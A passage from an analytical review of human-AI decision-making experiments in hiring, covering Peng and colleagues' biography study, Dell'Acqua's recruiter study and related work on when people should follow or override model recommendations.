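The team collected 397,907 biographies covering 28 occupations. Each began with a sentence giving the person's name and job title, and the job title served as the ground truth. The team then removed that sentence and masked names as well as it could, so participants and models had to infer the occupation from the rest of the text.

Participants worked on three pairs of occupations that models often confuse: attorneys and paralegals, surgeons and physicians, and professors and teachers. Each pair gives two tasks, such as finding attorneys among paralegals and finding paralegals among attorneys. For each of the six tasks, the team made 200 slates of eight biographies, four from the occupation sought and four from the other, with equal numbers of women and men in each group.

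The participants were US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. They had to select exactly four biographies from a slate. The instructions suggested spending about a minute on each profile, and the pay was $15 an hour. Some participants worked alone, and others saw recommendations from one of three advisers:

- The random adviser picked four biographies by coin flip.
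- The bag-of-words model gave a weight to each word in a biography, ignoring word order, and recommended the four biographies with the highest scores.
- The neural network, which had a single layer, also recommended its four highest-scoring biographies, but could combine words in more complicated ways.

Participants saw the same screen for all three. They were told that the recommendations came from an AI system trained on other biographies and that they could ignore them. They saw no confidence scores or explanations, and were not told what kind of model made the recommendations. Each person could take part in only one condition. The study ran in two batches in August and September 2019.

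The 1,200 slates contain 9,600 biographies. Peng and colleagues report 38,400 judgements, which matches one judgement per biography in each of the four human conditions (alone and with each adviser). They also mention 1,600 tasks per condition, but the total of 38,400 implies 1,200.

The experiment's measure is the true positive rate (TPR), which equals accuracy in this design. Suppose a participant looking for teachers sees four teachers and four professors, and selects three teachers and one professor. The TPR is 3/4, or 75%. Accuracy is also 75%, because the participant wrongly selected one professor and wrongly left out one teacher, so six of the eight decisions were right. In general, a participant who selects k of the four teachers also correctly rejects k of the four professors, so accuracy is 2k/8, which equals the TPR of k/4. Picking at random gives 50% on average.

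The fixed number of selections also meant that a participant who rejected a recommended candidate had to choose a replacement the model had not recommended. If both candidates were professors, the swap corrected one error and introduced another. A recruiter who can reject a bad recommendation without choosing a replacement has an easier task.

### The better model made the worse partner

The table shows accuracy in all seven conditions. The averages are simple arithmetic on the published figures and do not appear in the paper.

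| Occupation sought | Human-only | Random alone | Human + random | Neural network alone | Human + neural network | Bag-of-words alone | Human + bag-of-words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney | 60% | 51% | 57% | 79% | 66% | 78% | 70% |
| Paralegal | 60% | 49% | 56% | 87% | 68% | 78% | 70% |
| Physician | 52% | 49% | 52% | 85% | 61% | 85% | 66% |
| Surgeon | 61% | 51% | 61% | 89% | 68% | 82% | 74% |
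| Professor | 59% | 51% | 59% | 85% | 70% | 87% | 75% |
| Teacher | 53% | 50% | 54% | 86% | 61% | 87% | 74% |
| **Average** | **57.5%** | **50.2%** | **56.5%** | **85.2%** | **65.7%** | **82.8%** | **71.5%** |

Both trained models gave a statistically significant lift in every task, but neither achieved complementarity in any. With the neural network, the lift averaged 8.2 points and the shortfall 19.5, so the hybrid closed about 30% of the gap. With bag-of-words, the lift averaged 14 points and the shortfall 11.3, so it closed about 55%.

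The physician task gives the clearest comparison, because both models were 85% accurate alone. People reached 66% with bag-of-words and 61% with the neural network. In the teacher task, the neural network was one point less accurate than bag-of-words, but its hybrid was 13 points less accurate. Peng and colleagues tested each hybrid against the human-only condition, not against the other hybrid. However, the bag-of-words hybrid was the more accurate of the two in all six tasks, which is unlikely to be chance.

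These results make sense if people behaved like the random follower in the previous section, following the neural network on about 30% of cases and bag-of-words on about 55%. At 30%, the neural network's extra 2.3 points of accuracy add only 0.7 points to the hybrid. Raising that rate to 55% would have added about 7 points, taking the hybrid to about 73%, slightly above the bag-of-words hybrid. How often people followed the model therefore mattered far more than which model was more accurate.

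### What people did when the model was wrong

Peng and colleagues also found that participants accepted, on average, 62% of the random adviser's wrong recommendations, 62% of the neural network's and 76% of the bag-of-words model's. The bag-of-words rate was significantly higher than the random adviser's in all six tasks, while the neural network's was significantly higher only in the surgeon task.

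That doesn't show whether people could tell good advice from bad, because someone who accepts more of all kinds of advice will also accept more bad advice. The published tables don't include how often people overrode right recommendations, but it can be calculated from the model's accuracy, the hybrid's accuracy and how often people accepted wrong recommendations.

The surgeon task had 200 slates, for a total of 1,600 decisions. The neural network was correct on 89% of them, or 1,424, and wrong on 176. Participants accepted 64.5% of the wrong recommendations and so overrode about 62. Their final accuracy was 68%, or 1,088 correct decisions, so they must also have overridden about 398 correct recommendations (1,424 + 62 − 398 = 1,088).

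| Surgeon task, 1,600 decisions | Neural network | Bag-of-words |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations | 1,424 | 1,312 |
| Wrong recommendations | 176 | 288 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 62 (36%) | 55 (19%) |
| Right recommendations overridden | 398 (28%) | 183 (14%) |
| Right decisions in the end | 1,088 | 1,184 |
| Override rate for wrong advice ÷ override rate for right advice | 1.3 | 1.4 |
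| Ratio needed to equal the model | 8.1 | 4.6 |

Participants were only slightly more likely to override wrong advice than right advice, and were not nearly selective enough to match either model. They were hardly better at spotting bag-of-words' errors than the neural network's. They did better with bag-of-words because they overrode it about half as often as the neural network, and most of their overrides were mistakes.

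These rates are inferred from rounded tables, so the neural network's ratio could be anywhere from 1.2 to 1.3 and the bag-of-words ratio anywhere from 1.3 to 1.5. The difference between them may be due to rounding alone. The same calculation for the other tasks gives ratios between 0.8 and 1.9, but participants needed at least 3.5. The lowest ratio is for the physician task with bag-of-words, where participants overrode right advice more often than wrong advice. Averaged over the six tasks, people overrode 38% of the neural network's wrong recommendations and 29% of its right ones, compared with 24% and 19% for bag-of-words, which is a ratio of about 1.3 for both models.

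On average, participants showed no sign of knowing when to follow the model. They accepted wrong recommendations about as often as people who follow advice at random would, based on the study's figures for how often unaided participants happened to agree with each model. Someone who followed the neural network on a random 30% of cases and otherwise decided alone would accept about 61% of its wrong recommendations, and participants accepted 62%. Someone who followed bag-of-words on a random 55% of cases would accept about 76%, the same as the real figure. These are averages over many people, and they would look much the same if some participants accepted everything and others ignored the recommendations.

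Participants also had little to contribute. The agreement figures imply that, unaided, they were right on about 55% of the decisions that the neural network got wrong, compared with 50% for random guessing. The person, the model or both were right in about 93% of cases, but most of the apparent room for complementarity comes from lucky guesses, which nobody can learn when to trust.

Random advice did no significant harm in any task, although people did not ignore it. Their decisions matched the coin flips about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for people who never saw them. Decisions matched the neural network's advice hardly more often, about 69% of the time, even though the network was right 85% of the time. Random advice probably did little damage because unaided participants were only about 7 points more accurate than the coin. Bad advice could do much more harm to a recruiter who is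 80% accurate alone.

### Was bag-of-words easier to understand?

Peng and colleagues suggest that people followed bag-of-words more because it is easier to interpret. It makes predictions by adding up the weights of words, so people may be able to form an idea of how it works and come to trust it, which is harder with a neural network. They offer this only as a possible explanation, and their experiment does little to support it.

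Participants saw no word weights or explanations, and they didn't know what kind of model they had. According to the paper, each person saw one slate, so they had eight recommendations from which to work out how the model behaved. The study did not measure how well participants understood the model, for example by asking them to predict its recommendations.

Since the screens were otherwise identical, the choice of model could affect people only through which four candidates it recommended. Perhaps bag-of-words tended to pick biographies with telltale words. A participant who checked a candidate recommended as a surgeon and saw the word "surgery" might feel reassured, even if the candidate was a physician who refers patients for surgery. The recommendations would then be more convincing even if nobody understood the model. Unaided participants agreed with both models equally often, about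 56% of the time, so bag-of-words wasn't simply choosing the candidates people would have chosen anyway.

A fairly simple way to test this is to compare the two conditions on slates where both models recommended the same four candidates. Such slates presumably exist, and participants in both conditions would have seen the same screen. If people still conformed more to bag-of-words on these slates, the cause would have to be chance or a difference between the two groups of participants. The team released all 38,400 judgements as Microsoft's *Hybrid Hiring* (2022), which should allow this comparison and provide exact override rates to replace the inferred ones. No published reanalysis seems to exist. The framework of Guo and colleagues would suit the question well, but they demonstrated it on data from three other teams.

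Peng and colleagues cite earlier work to support their explanation, but one set of experiments they cite fits it rather badly. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), about 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Some saw a simple model with two inputs and visible weights, and others saw a black box with eight inputs. Both models gave the same recommendations. Participants were better at predicting what the simple model would recommend, so they understood it better, but they followed it no more closely than the black box.

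In the first two of those experiments, people who could see a model's weights were also worse at correcting a large mistake, an inflated price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The effect essentially disappeared when the researchers pointed out the unusual apartments, which suggests that the extra detail had distracted people from noticing them. Participants in the biography experiment had no such detail to distract them, so their high acceptance of bag-of-words errors probably has a different cause.

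### Other experiments with the same kind of biographies

Several other teams have used biographies from the same source, and some did show people explanations. The closest parallel is *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021). In its biography task, 1,296 crowdworkers chose between five professions for each biography, some with help from another bag-of-words model. People alone were right 63.5% of the time and the model 84.1%. Seeing the model's predictions with the most important words highlighted made people significantly more accurate, but still significantly less accurate than the model.

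Liu and colleagues thought people might contribute more when the model faced unfamiliar material. They trained it only on biographies of at least 281 characters and then tested it on shorter ones. The model's accuracy fell to 76.6% while unaided people scored 68.4%, which cut the gap from about 21 points to 8. Assisted people still didn't beat the model. Letting them delete words and watch how the prediction changed didn't help either. A better model therefore still gives lift without complementarity when the participants and interface are different and there are five possible answers.

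Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, had 600 crowdworkers decide whether each of 14 biographies belonged to a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same AI recommendations, 8 right and 6 wrong. One group saw no explanation, another saw job-related words highlighted, and a third saw words associated with gender highlighted. Accuracy was 59.5% without highlights, 56.9% with job-related ones and 58.0% with gendered ones, and the differences were not significant. People overrode more recommendations when the highlights were gendered than when they were job-related, but neither kind improved the ratio of helpful to harmful overrides.

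As in the contrast between the neural network and bag-of-words, people changed how often they overrode the advice without getting better at choosing when. With a strong model, fewer overrides mean higher accuracy, so a persuasive explanation can look helpful even if it teaches people nothing. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a review of explanation studies, raises the same doubt about experiments in which explanations improved accuracy.

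One experiment with these biographies did achieve complementarity. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested 26 people, half of them on biographies from five professions. Participants first judged 16 biographies alone and were right 60% of the time. They then judged the same biographies with help from a model that was right 62.5% of the time. For half of the biographies, they saw highlighted words. For the other half, they saw the two most similar biographies from the training data, each with the model's prediction and the true profession.

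| 104 decisions of each kind | Highlighted words | Similar biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Model's right predictions | 65 | 65 |
| Model's errors that people corrected | 9 of 39 | 19 of 39 |
| Right predictions that people spoiled | 7 of 65 | 10 of 65 |
| Final accuracy | 64.4% | 71.2% |

When shown similar biographies, people were about three times as likely to correct an error as to change a correct prediction to a wrong one. They often rejected a prediction after seeing that the model had been wrong about both similar people. One participant rejected "teacher" because the biography mentioned sophisticated art venues, as did the biographies of the two similar people, both professors. From these examples, people learned something about where the model fails and also got new information, the true occupations of comparable people.

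But the study was small, and its participants were mostly highly educated people with experience of machine learning. The researchers also deliberately included many of the model's errors, which made it easy to beat. On a normal sample, the model was right about 75% of the time. If people corrected errors and changed right answers to wrong ones at the same rates with a model that was 85% accurate, they would be right about 79% of the time. That is better than either hybrid in the experiment by Peng and colleagues, but still worse than the model alone. Showing similar past cases looks like the most promising of these designs, but an employer would still need luck to improve on a strong model with it.

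### From guessing occupations to hiring

The crowdworkers were right 57.5% of the time on a task where guessing gives 50%, so they are a poor stand-in for recruiters who know the field. Some of their difficulty came from the task itself. The occupations overlap, since surgeons are physicians and professors teach, and the "right" answer was whichever title the person had used in the first sentence of the biography. The models were trained on more than 250,000 biographies, which showed how people with each title tend to describe themselves, while participants had only a short description of the occupation and their general knowledge. Part of the models' lead may therefore come from familiarity with how people use job titles, which has little to do with judging candidates. However, the participants were not especially rushed, since the suggested minute per profile is about twice the median time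 that recruiters spent on a résumé in the software-engineering study.

Occupation is also odd to screen for, since applicants normally state it. It makes more sense when a recruiter searches the web for people who haven't applied. Researchers still use it as a substitute for suitability. *Foundation Models at Work* (2025), for example, counts a recommendation as correct when the occupation in a biography matches the one in a job advertisement. But a hospital hiring a surgeon usually has many applications from surgeons and needs to know which of them are good.

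*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) comes closer to that question. It uses about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs and counts a candidate as successful if they reached a stage such as an on-site interview, an offer or a hire. Because these labels reflect employers' own choices, they can't show whether a recruiter or a model is the better judge.

The design also gave people and models the same text and nothing else. The experiment is therefore good evidence about people who check a model's work using only the model's inputs, as in much résumé screening, but weak evidence about recruiters who have information the model lacks.

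Both trained models are very simple by the standards of 2026, and a current language model would probably do better on the same slates. If people still followed the model on 30% of cases, increasing its accuracy from 85% to 95% would raise the hybrid's accuracy from about 66% to about 69%, and the hybrid's shortfall relative to the model alone would grow from 19.5 points to 26.

The 30% and 55% figures are unlikely to be constant. They come from Americans who spent a few minutes with an unnamed "AI" in 2019, before most people had used a chatbot. People who now use AI every day may defer to it more, or may have learned to distrust it. Participants also treated the two models very differently even though the screens were identical, so an employer can't assume that a figure measured with one model will hold for the next.

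## Professional recruiters given better and worse models

Crowdworkers who guess occupations are easy to beat, and nobody told them how accurate their model was. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters and told those with a model how accurate it was. Recruiters whose model was 85% accurate were not measurably more accurate than those whose model was 75% accurate, and both groups made many more mistakes than the better model would have made alone. The experiment is widely cited as showing that worse AI makes better teams, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

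### Forty-four applications each

Dell'Acqua found the recruiters on an online freelancing platform and paid their usual rates, which averaged $40.25 an hour, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. All had at least a year's experience. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software-engineering job and decided which applicants to call for an interview. Dell'Acqua instructed them to judge only mathematical ability. They could call as many applicants as they liked, so, unlike participants in the biography experiment, a recruiter who rejected a recommended applicant did not have to find a replacement.

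Dell'Acqua built the applications from the OECD's international survey of adult skills, which tests numeracy and also provided the ground truth. A decision was correct if the recruiter called an applicant above a set level of ability or passed over one below it. Recruiters clicked buttons to reveal parts of each application, such as education, and the website recorded their clicks and time.

Dell'Acqua assigned the recruiters at random to four conditions:

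- **No advice.**
- **A 75% accurate model**, which combined two middling algorithms from an earlier project in which about 400 software engineers had tried to predict the survey's maths scores.
- **An 85% accurate model**, the best algorithm from that project.
- **Perfect advice**, which simply reported the truth. The instructions described it as right more than 99% of the time.

The recruiters judged the first four applications alone and the next eight with whatever advice their condition provided, and learned after each decision whether it was right. The main results include only the last 32 applications, on which recruiters received no feedback. Dell'Acqua dropped 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, leaving 162 recruiters and 5,184 decisions.

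### How better advice could lower accuracy

Dell'Acqua designed the experiment to test a theory about effort. In the theory, an applicant is suitable with probability p, and a model gives the recruiter a signal s between 0 and 1. High signals point to suitable applicants. A number a sets the model's precision. When a is 1 the signal is pure noise, and as a grows the signals move towards 1 for suitable applicants and 0 for unsuitable ones. The recruiter turns the signal into a probability using Bayes' rule:

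P(suitable | s) = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1 − p)·(1 − s)^(a−1)]

The recruiter then either goes with the more likely answer or checks the application at a cost of C. A correct decision is worth 1, and checking always reveals the truth, so checking is worth 1 − C. Going with the more likely answer is worth the probability that it is right. The recruiter therefore checks only when the probability that the applicant is suitable lies between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.1, the recruiter checks whenever they are less than 90% sure.

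A recruiter with a more precise model is unsure less often, so they check fewer applications, and some of the decisions they don't check are wrong. They make no mistakes with a useless model, because they check everything, or with a perfect model, even though they check nothing. Accuracy is lower between these extremes, so a better model can lead to worse decisions.

This result depends heavily on checking always revealing the truth, but the experiment's unaided recruiters were right only 72.3% of the time. The table applies Dell'Acqua's formulas to an invented case in which half the applicants are suitable and checking costs 0.1. The last two columns assume that a checked decision is right 72.3% of the time, whatever the application, and that the recruiter checks only when it is worth the cost.

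| Model-only accuracy | Share checked, if checks are always right | Hybrid accuracy | Share checked, if checks are 72.3% right | Hybrid accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 72.3% |
| 75% | 80% | 99.0% | 25% | 79.0% |
| 85% | 49% | 98.4% | 12% | 86.9% |
| 95% | 16% | 99.1% | 3% | 95.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Moving from the 75% model to the 85% model lowers accuracy by 0.6 points if checks are always right, but raises it by about 8 points if checks are as fallible as the real recruiters. Whatever the cost of checking, recruiters this fallible would reach at most 80% accuracy with the weaker model and at least 85% with the stronger one. At a checking cost of 0.1, checks would have to be right about 98% of the time for recruiters to do better with the weaker model.

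Dell'Acqua acknowledges that perfect checking is a simplification and expects a more realistic version to give a J-shaped curve, with accuracy dipping at first and then rising well above its starting point. In the invented case, accuracy dips only with very weak models. For example, a model with 60% accuracy would lower the recruiter's accuracy from 72.3% to 71.3%.

Another of Dell'Acqua's theorems holds that people who underrate a model make better decisions with it, because extra checking can only help. Dell'Acqua notes that the theorem excludes cases where the model is more accurate than the person, who may then give its advice too little weight. It therefore doesn't cover the recruiters with the 85% model, which was more accurate than they were.

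### Almost no difference in right and wrong decisions

The table adds each condition's estimated effect, adjusted for recruiters' characteristics, to the average for recruiters without advice. Lift and shortfall are in percentage points.

| Advice | Hybrid accuracy | Lift | Shortfall | Share of the gap closed | Confidence-weighted score | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (human-only) | 72.3% | – | – | – | 7.08 | 20.2 |
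| 75% model | 75.4% | 3.1 | none | 115% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| 85% model | 74.4% | 2.1 | 10.6 | 17% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Perfect advice | 84.8% | 12.5 | 15.2 | 45% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the weaker model were right one percentage point more often than recruiters with the stronger one. The p-value was about 0.5, so if the two models were equally helpful, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. That p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 3 points either way, so the weaker model might have been anywhere from 4 points more helpful to 2 points less. The stronger model's ten extra points of accuracy therefore probably improved these recruiters' accuracy by no more than 2 points, and perhaps not at all.

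The 115% in the table is no real evidence of complementarity, because those recruiters beat their model by only 0.4 points and the standard error on the lift was 1.5 points. The model's accuracy is also a round number. With the 85% model, the lift was too small to distinguish from zero. Recruiters closed about 17% of the gap, less than either group of crowdworkers in the biography experiment, though the estimate is imprecise.

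Dell'Acqua also scored decisions from 1 to 10, taking into account how confident recruiters said they were. A right decision made with extreme confidence scores 10, a right one made with no confidence scores 6, and a wrong one made with extreme confidence scores 1. The weaker model's advantage on this scale had borderline statistical significance, with a p-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on which characteristics the analysis adjusted for.

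Most of that advantage must come from differences in the recruiters' confidence. One more right decision in every hundred can raise the average score by at most 0.09, and the two groups were 0.21 apart. Recruiters with the weaker model were apparently more confident when they were right, or less confident when they were wrong. That would help an employer who sends doubtful cases to a second reader, but it wouldn't change who gets an interview if the employer only acts on each yes or no.

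Recruiters given perfect advice also sometimes followed their own judgement instead. Their instructions described the advice as almost always right, and it had never been wrong in eight practice rounds with feedback. They still overrode about 15% of the recommendations, each time mistakenly. Their accuracy was 84.8%, about the same as that of the 85% model alone.

These results don't fit the effort theory well. In the theory, unaided recruiters are always right, so imperfect advice can never give lift. The theory also rules out a shortfall, because people overrule the model only when they have found out the truth. But the 75% model gave lift, and the 85% model had a shortfall of more than 10 points.

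### Ten more seconds per application

The time recruiters took is the strongest evidence that their effort changed. Those with the 75% model spent about 10 seconds longer on each application than those with no advice, who averaged 20 seconds. They took significantly longer than those with the 85% model.

Recruiters with the 85% model spent only 1.4 seconds less than recruiters with no model, well within the margin of error. That difference is too small to show that the good model made recruiters careless, as the phrase "falling asleep at the wheel" suggests. Recruiters with the weaker model took longer than those with no model. The theory doesn't predict this, because in the theory a recruiter with no advice already checks everything, so no model should make anyone check more.

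The number of clicks did not differ significantly. Unaided recruiters clicked about eight times per application, and those with the weaker model averaged less than one additional click. They opened roughly the same amount of information but took longer over it, perhaps partly because they were weighing a recommendation they didn't quite trust against their own view. The extra time would add up to nearly three hours over a thousand applications.

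Dell'Acqua's abstract also credits recruiters who had the weaker model with learning to work with it and improving. The accuracy figures for the two halves of the main task don't support this:

| Advice | First 16 scored applications | Last 16 scored applications |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 73.8% |
| 75% model | 74.2% | 76.9% |
| 85% model | 72.8% | 76.3% |
| Perfect advice | 84.4% | 85.8% |

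From the first half to the second, recruiters' accuracy rose by about 3 points with no advice, slightly less with the weaker model and slightly more with the stronger one. Dell'Acqua calls these increases minimal.

A further analysis is meant to show that following the 85% model more often lowered performance. It compares the recruiters who had the two imperfect models and attributes the difference in their accuracy to those with the stronger model following it more. The estimate is close to zero and very uncertain for right-or-wrong decisions, and only marginally significant for the confidence-weighted score. The method also assumes that the choice of model affects accuracy only through how often people follow it, which can't be true when the models give different recommendations. Recruiters who followed the 85% model every time would have been right about 85% of the time, so following it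 more cannot in general have lowered their performance.

### Experienced recruiters

Dell'Acqua found that the weaker model mainly benefited experienced recruiters. After the task, 72% of recruiters agreed that they had considerable experience in recruitment, and 30% that they had used AI advice in recruiting before. The table shows accuracy by each kind of experience.

| Group | No advice | 75% model | 85% model | Perfect advice |
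|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less recruitment experience | 69.9% | 70.3% | 72.4% | 86.7% |
| More recruitment experience | 73.2% | 76.3% | 74.2% | 84.1% |
| Less experience of AI advice | 71.9% | 73.8% | 74.2% | 86.2% |
| More experience of AI advice | 72.9% | 77.5% | 73.5% | 80.8% |

With the weaker model, experienced recruiters gained about 3 points over working alone, while inexperienced recruiters gained almost nothing. With perfect advice, the experienced recruiters gained less. Dell'Acqua attributes this to experienced recruiters being more willing to think for themselves, which helps when the advice is often wrong but hurts when it is always right.

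This is plausible, and it would be awkward for employers, who tend to give senior staff the final say over a model. But only 49 of the recruiters in the analysis were in the less experienced group, about a dozen per condition, and judging by the published standard errors, chance could account for the differences between the two groups. The measure of experience is also a self-rating, which recruiters gave after finishing the task.

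Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't show that experts can improve on a strong model. Experienced recruiters with the 85% accurate model were right 74.2% of the time, almost 11 percentage points less than if they had accepted every recommendation.

### The headline and Collins's reply

The experiment became famous through accounts that claim more than its results support. The business-school professor Ethan Mollick wrote on Big Think that recruiters with better AI did worse than those with poorer AI, followed the AI blindly and did not improve over time. In his book *Co-Intelligence*, he added that they also did worse than recruiters with no AI, but their estimated accuracy in the experiment was about 2 points higher. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, from Harvard Business School's AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua worked, calls the results "clear and striking", but adds that employers should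 not simply install worse models and suggests designing the process to keep people attentive.

In the blog post *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) compares recruiters using a model with the model alone. On its own, the 85% model would have been more accurate than every group given imperfect advice. Recruiters using it lowered its accuracy from 85% to about 74%, and those using the 75% model did not improve on it. Collins concludes that the recruiters should have deferred to the model more, and that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

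This seems right on the experiment's terms. With a thousand applications, an employer that had both models would get about 754 correct decisions from recruiters using the weaker model, 744 from recruiters using the stronger one, and 850 from the stronger model alone. Choosing the weaker model to keep recruiters attentive would at best produce 10 more correct decisions than giving them the stronger one, and 96 fewer than using the stronger model alone. The choice is closer for an employer that must keep a person in the decision, but a difference of one percentage point with a p-value of 0.5 is little reason to buy a worse model.

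Collins also points out that the two models were described differently. The instructions said the 85% model had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the 75% model had performed "well" and made "some". The company was "very pleased" with the 85% model and "pleased" with the 75% model. Any of these words might have made recruiters more careful, and Collins suspects the accuracy figures themselves made no difference.

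The wording probably mattered because recruiters could learn so little about the model from the practice rounds. In eight applications, a model with 75% accuracy makes two mistakes on average, and one with 85% accuracy makes 1.2. If mistakes occur at random, the weaker model has about a 10% chance of making none, and the better one about 27%. Few recruiters could have worked out from this which model they had, so they must have relied largely on the description.

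A new experiment could separate the effect of the model's accuracy from that of its description by giving some recruiters the 85% model with the cautious description. If they took longer and made better use of it, an employer could have both an accurate model and attentive recruiters. Collins expects the difference in recruiters' accuracy to disappear in a replication, but is more optimistic that the difference in time spent would hold up. That seems right, because the evidence on time is much stronger. No direct replication seems to exist, and the HBS AI Institute still cites the 2022 working paper.

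### Ignoring good advice

In experiments on other tasks, people fall further short of the best possible use of advice when the advice is good, because they accept too little of it. If over-trust were the main danger of accurate models, people would also fall further short with good models, but because they accepted too much.

In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 participants did a detection task with and without a diagnostic aid. The experiment varied the task's difficulty and the aid's reliability, and compared participants' accuracy with what they could have achieved by optimally combining their own judgement with the aid's. They fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. People should rely on the aid most in these conditions, but the participants did not increase their reliance enough.

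In *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, Starke and Baber (2020) also told people how reliable their aid was. Thirty-six participants looked for financial fraud, first alone and then with a system that highlighted important information. Some were told that the system was 100% reliable, some 90% and some 80%, and the rest were told nothing. Those with the 100% system followed it, reached a median of 100% correct, and halved both their decision time and the number of sources they looked at. Everyone else looked at the information much as before and was less accurate than the system.

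People in that study became less vigilant only when the system was 100% reliable. When it was 90% reliable, they kept searching, though they would have done better to search less. The study had only about nine people per group, so it provides little evidence about the size of these effects. It does suggest why Dell'Acqua's recruiters resisted perfect advice, since the description "almost always correct", unlike "100% reliable", leaves room for one's own judgement.

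Results from luggage screening are similar. Rieger and Manzey (2020), who tested people with more and less reliable aids under time pressure, note that people working with automated aids often do worse than one would expect given the automation. *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, draws on later work by the same researchers and others. It argues that early researchers were right to worry about people following faulty systems, but that people overriding good ones is now the more pressing problem.

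The article gives several reasons why people depart from a model's recommendations. People who are responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, and approving every recommendation feels wrong to them even when it would be most accurate. They also treat a system as less reliable than its published record shows, and may reject advice from a machine that they would take from a colleague. A recruiter whose job is to review a model's shortlist has an especially strong reason to change something, because leaving the list unchanged can make it look as if the recruiter didn't review it.

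### When lost attention does cost accuracy

None of this makes the effort argument wrong in general. Suppose a recruiter checks a share g of a model's recommendations and accepts the rest. Among those they check, they override a share c of the wrong ones and a share s of the right ones. With a model of accuracy m,

hybrid accuracy = m + g·[c·(1 − m) − s·m]

Checking less lowers accuracy only if the term in square brackets is positive, which is the override condition again. If overrides do more harm than good, accuracy improves when a recruiter stops checking. This is, in effect, Collins's reply about the 85% model.

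A hypothetical recruiter has spoken to every applicant. When they check a recommendation, they catch 80% of errors and wrongly override only 2% of good advice. With a model that is 75% accurate, they check every recommendation and reach 93.5% accuracy. With a model that is 85% accurate, they relax, check only one application in three, and reach 88.4%. The better model has made the team worse, as Dell'Acqua feared. Checking everything would have raised accuracy to 95.3%. To match their result with the weaker model, the recruiter would need to check at least 83% of applications.

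Dell'Acqua's recruiters could not do this. They had never met the applicants, and their instructions said that they were seeing only some of each person's qualifications. The task gave them no private information about mathematical ability. The argument about effort is strongest when recruiters have such information, a case the experiment didn't test.

Keeping people attentive also gets harder as models improve, because there are fewer errors to find. At 20 seconds per application, a recruiter who catches every error finds one about every 80 seconds with a model that is 75% accurate, every 400 seconds at 95%, and every 33 minutes at 99%. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites theoretical work by Bastani and Cachon on contracts for human overseers, in which more reliable AI can make vigilance harder to reward. A bonus for each error caught pays almost nothing when errors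 are rare, and a bonus for overall accuracy, like the one in Dell'Acqua's experiment, pays people well for just accepting a good model's advice.

The same paper describes De Véricourt and Gurkan's theory that people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, because of how they choose what to verify and how little they experiment. This is hard for recruiters to avoid, because the selective labels problem keeps them from seeing when they were wrong to reject an applicant the model recommended.

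## Recommendations designed around what the human knows

Dell'Acqua's recruiters had no private information about applicants' mathematical ability. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) ran a simulated hiring experiment in which the person and the algorithm each had important information that the other lacked. According to the November 2026 version of the paper, unaided subjects were right 69.5% of the time, and no algorithm deciding alone could do better than 76%. Subjects with the best set of recommendations were right 81.6% of the time, even though those recommendations alone would have been right only 72% of the time. This is complementarity, because the subjects and the algorithm together did better than either could alone.

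### Twenty-five invented applicants

Each of 1,083 online subjects made 25 hiring decisions. Every applicant had a role (engineering, sales or communications) and a personality type from A to E. Subjects saw only the role, and the algorithm used only the type. Subjects knew how role and type together determined who was suitable. The table shows a pool of applicants that fits the paper's published totals.

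| Type | 2 engineering applicants | 2 sales applicants | 1 communications applicant | Suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | suitable | unsuitable | unsuitable | 2 of 5 |
| B | suitable | suitable | unsuitable | 4 of 5 |
| C | suitable | suitable | unsuitable | 4 of 5 |
| D | suitable | suitable | suitable | 5 of 5 |
| E | suitable | unsuitable | suitable | 3 of 5 |

Someone who knows only the role does best by hiring everyone in engineering and sales and nobody in communications, which gets 19 of the 25 decisions (76%) right. An algorithm given only the type does best by rejecting type A and hiring everyone else, which also gets 19 right.

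McLaughlin and Spiess assigned subjects at random to five groups:

- **Control** subjects got no recommendations.
- **Predictive** subjects got the algorithm's best stand-alone decision for each type.
- **Complementary** subjects got the best decision for each type leaving out engineers, whom a sensible subject hires anyway.
- **Triage** subjects got the Predictive recommendation only if it was right for at least half of the applicants on whom a sensible subject would have decided the other way. Otherwise they got none.
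- **Complementary Triage** subjects got the Complementary recommendations after a similar filter, which again left out engineers.

| Type | Predictive | Complementary | Triage | Complementary Triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| B | hire | hire | none | none |
| C | hire | hire | none | none |
| D | hire | hire | hire | hire |
| E | hire | reject | hire | reject |

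### Why the best prediction can be the wrong advice

Predictive and Complementary recommendations differ only for type E. Three of the five type E applicants are suitable, so an algorithm deciding alone should hire all five. But two of the suitable ones are engineers, and a sensible subject hires engineers whatever the algorithm recommends. The recommendation can change only the decisions about the other three applicants, who are two unsuitable sales applicants and one suitable communications applicant. If the subject follows the recommendation for those three, recommending "hire" leads to three right decisions out of five, and recommending "reject" leads to four.

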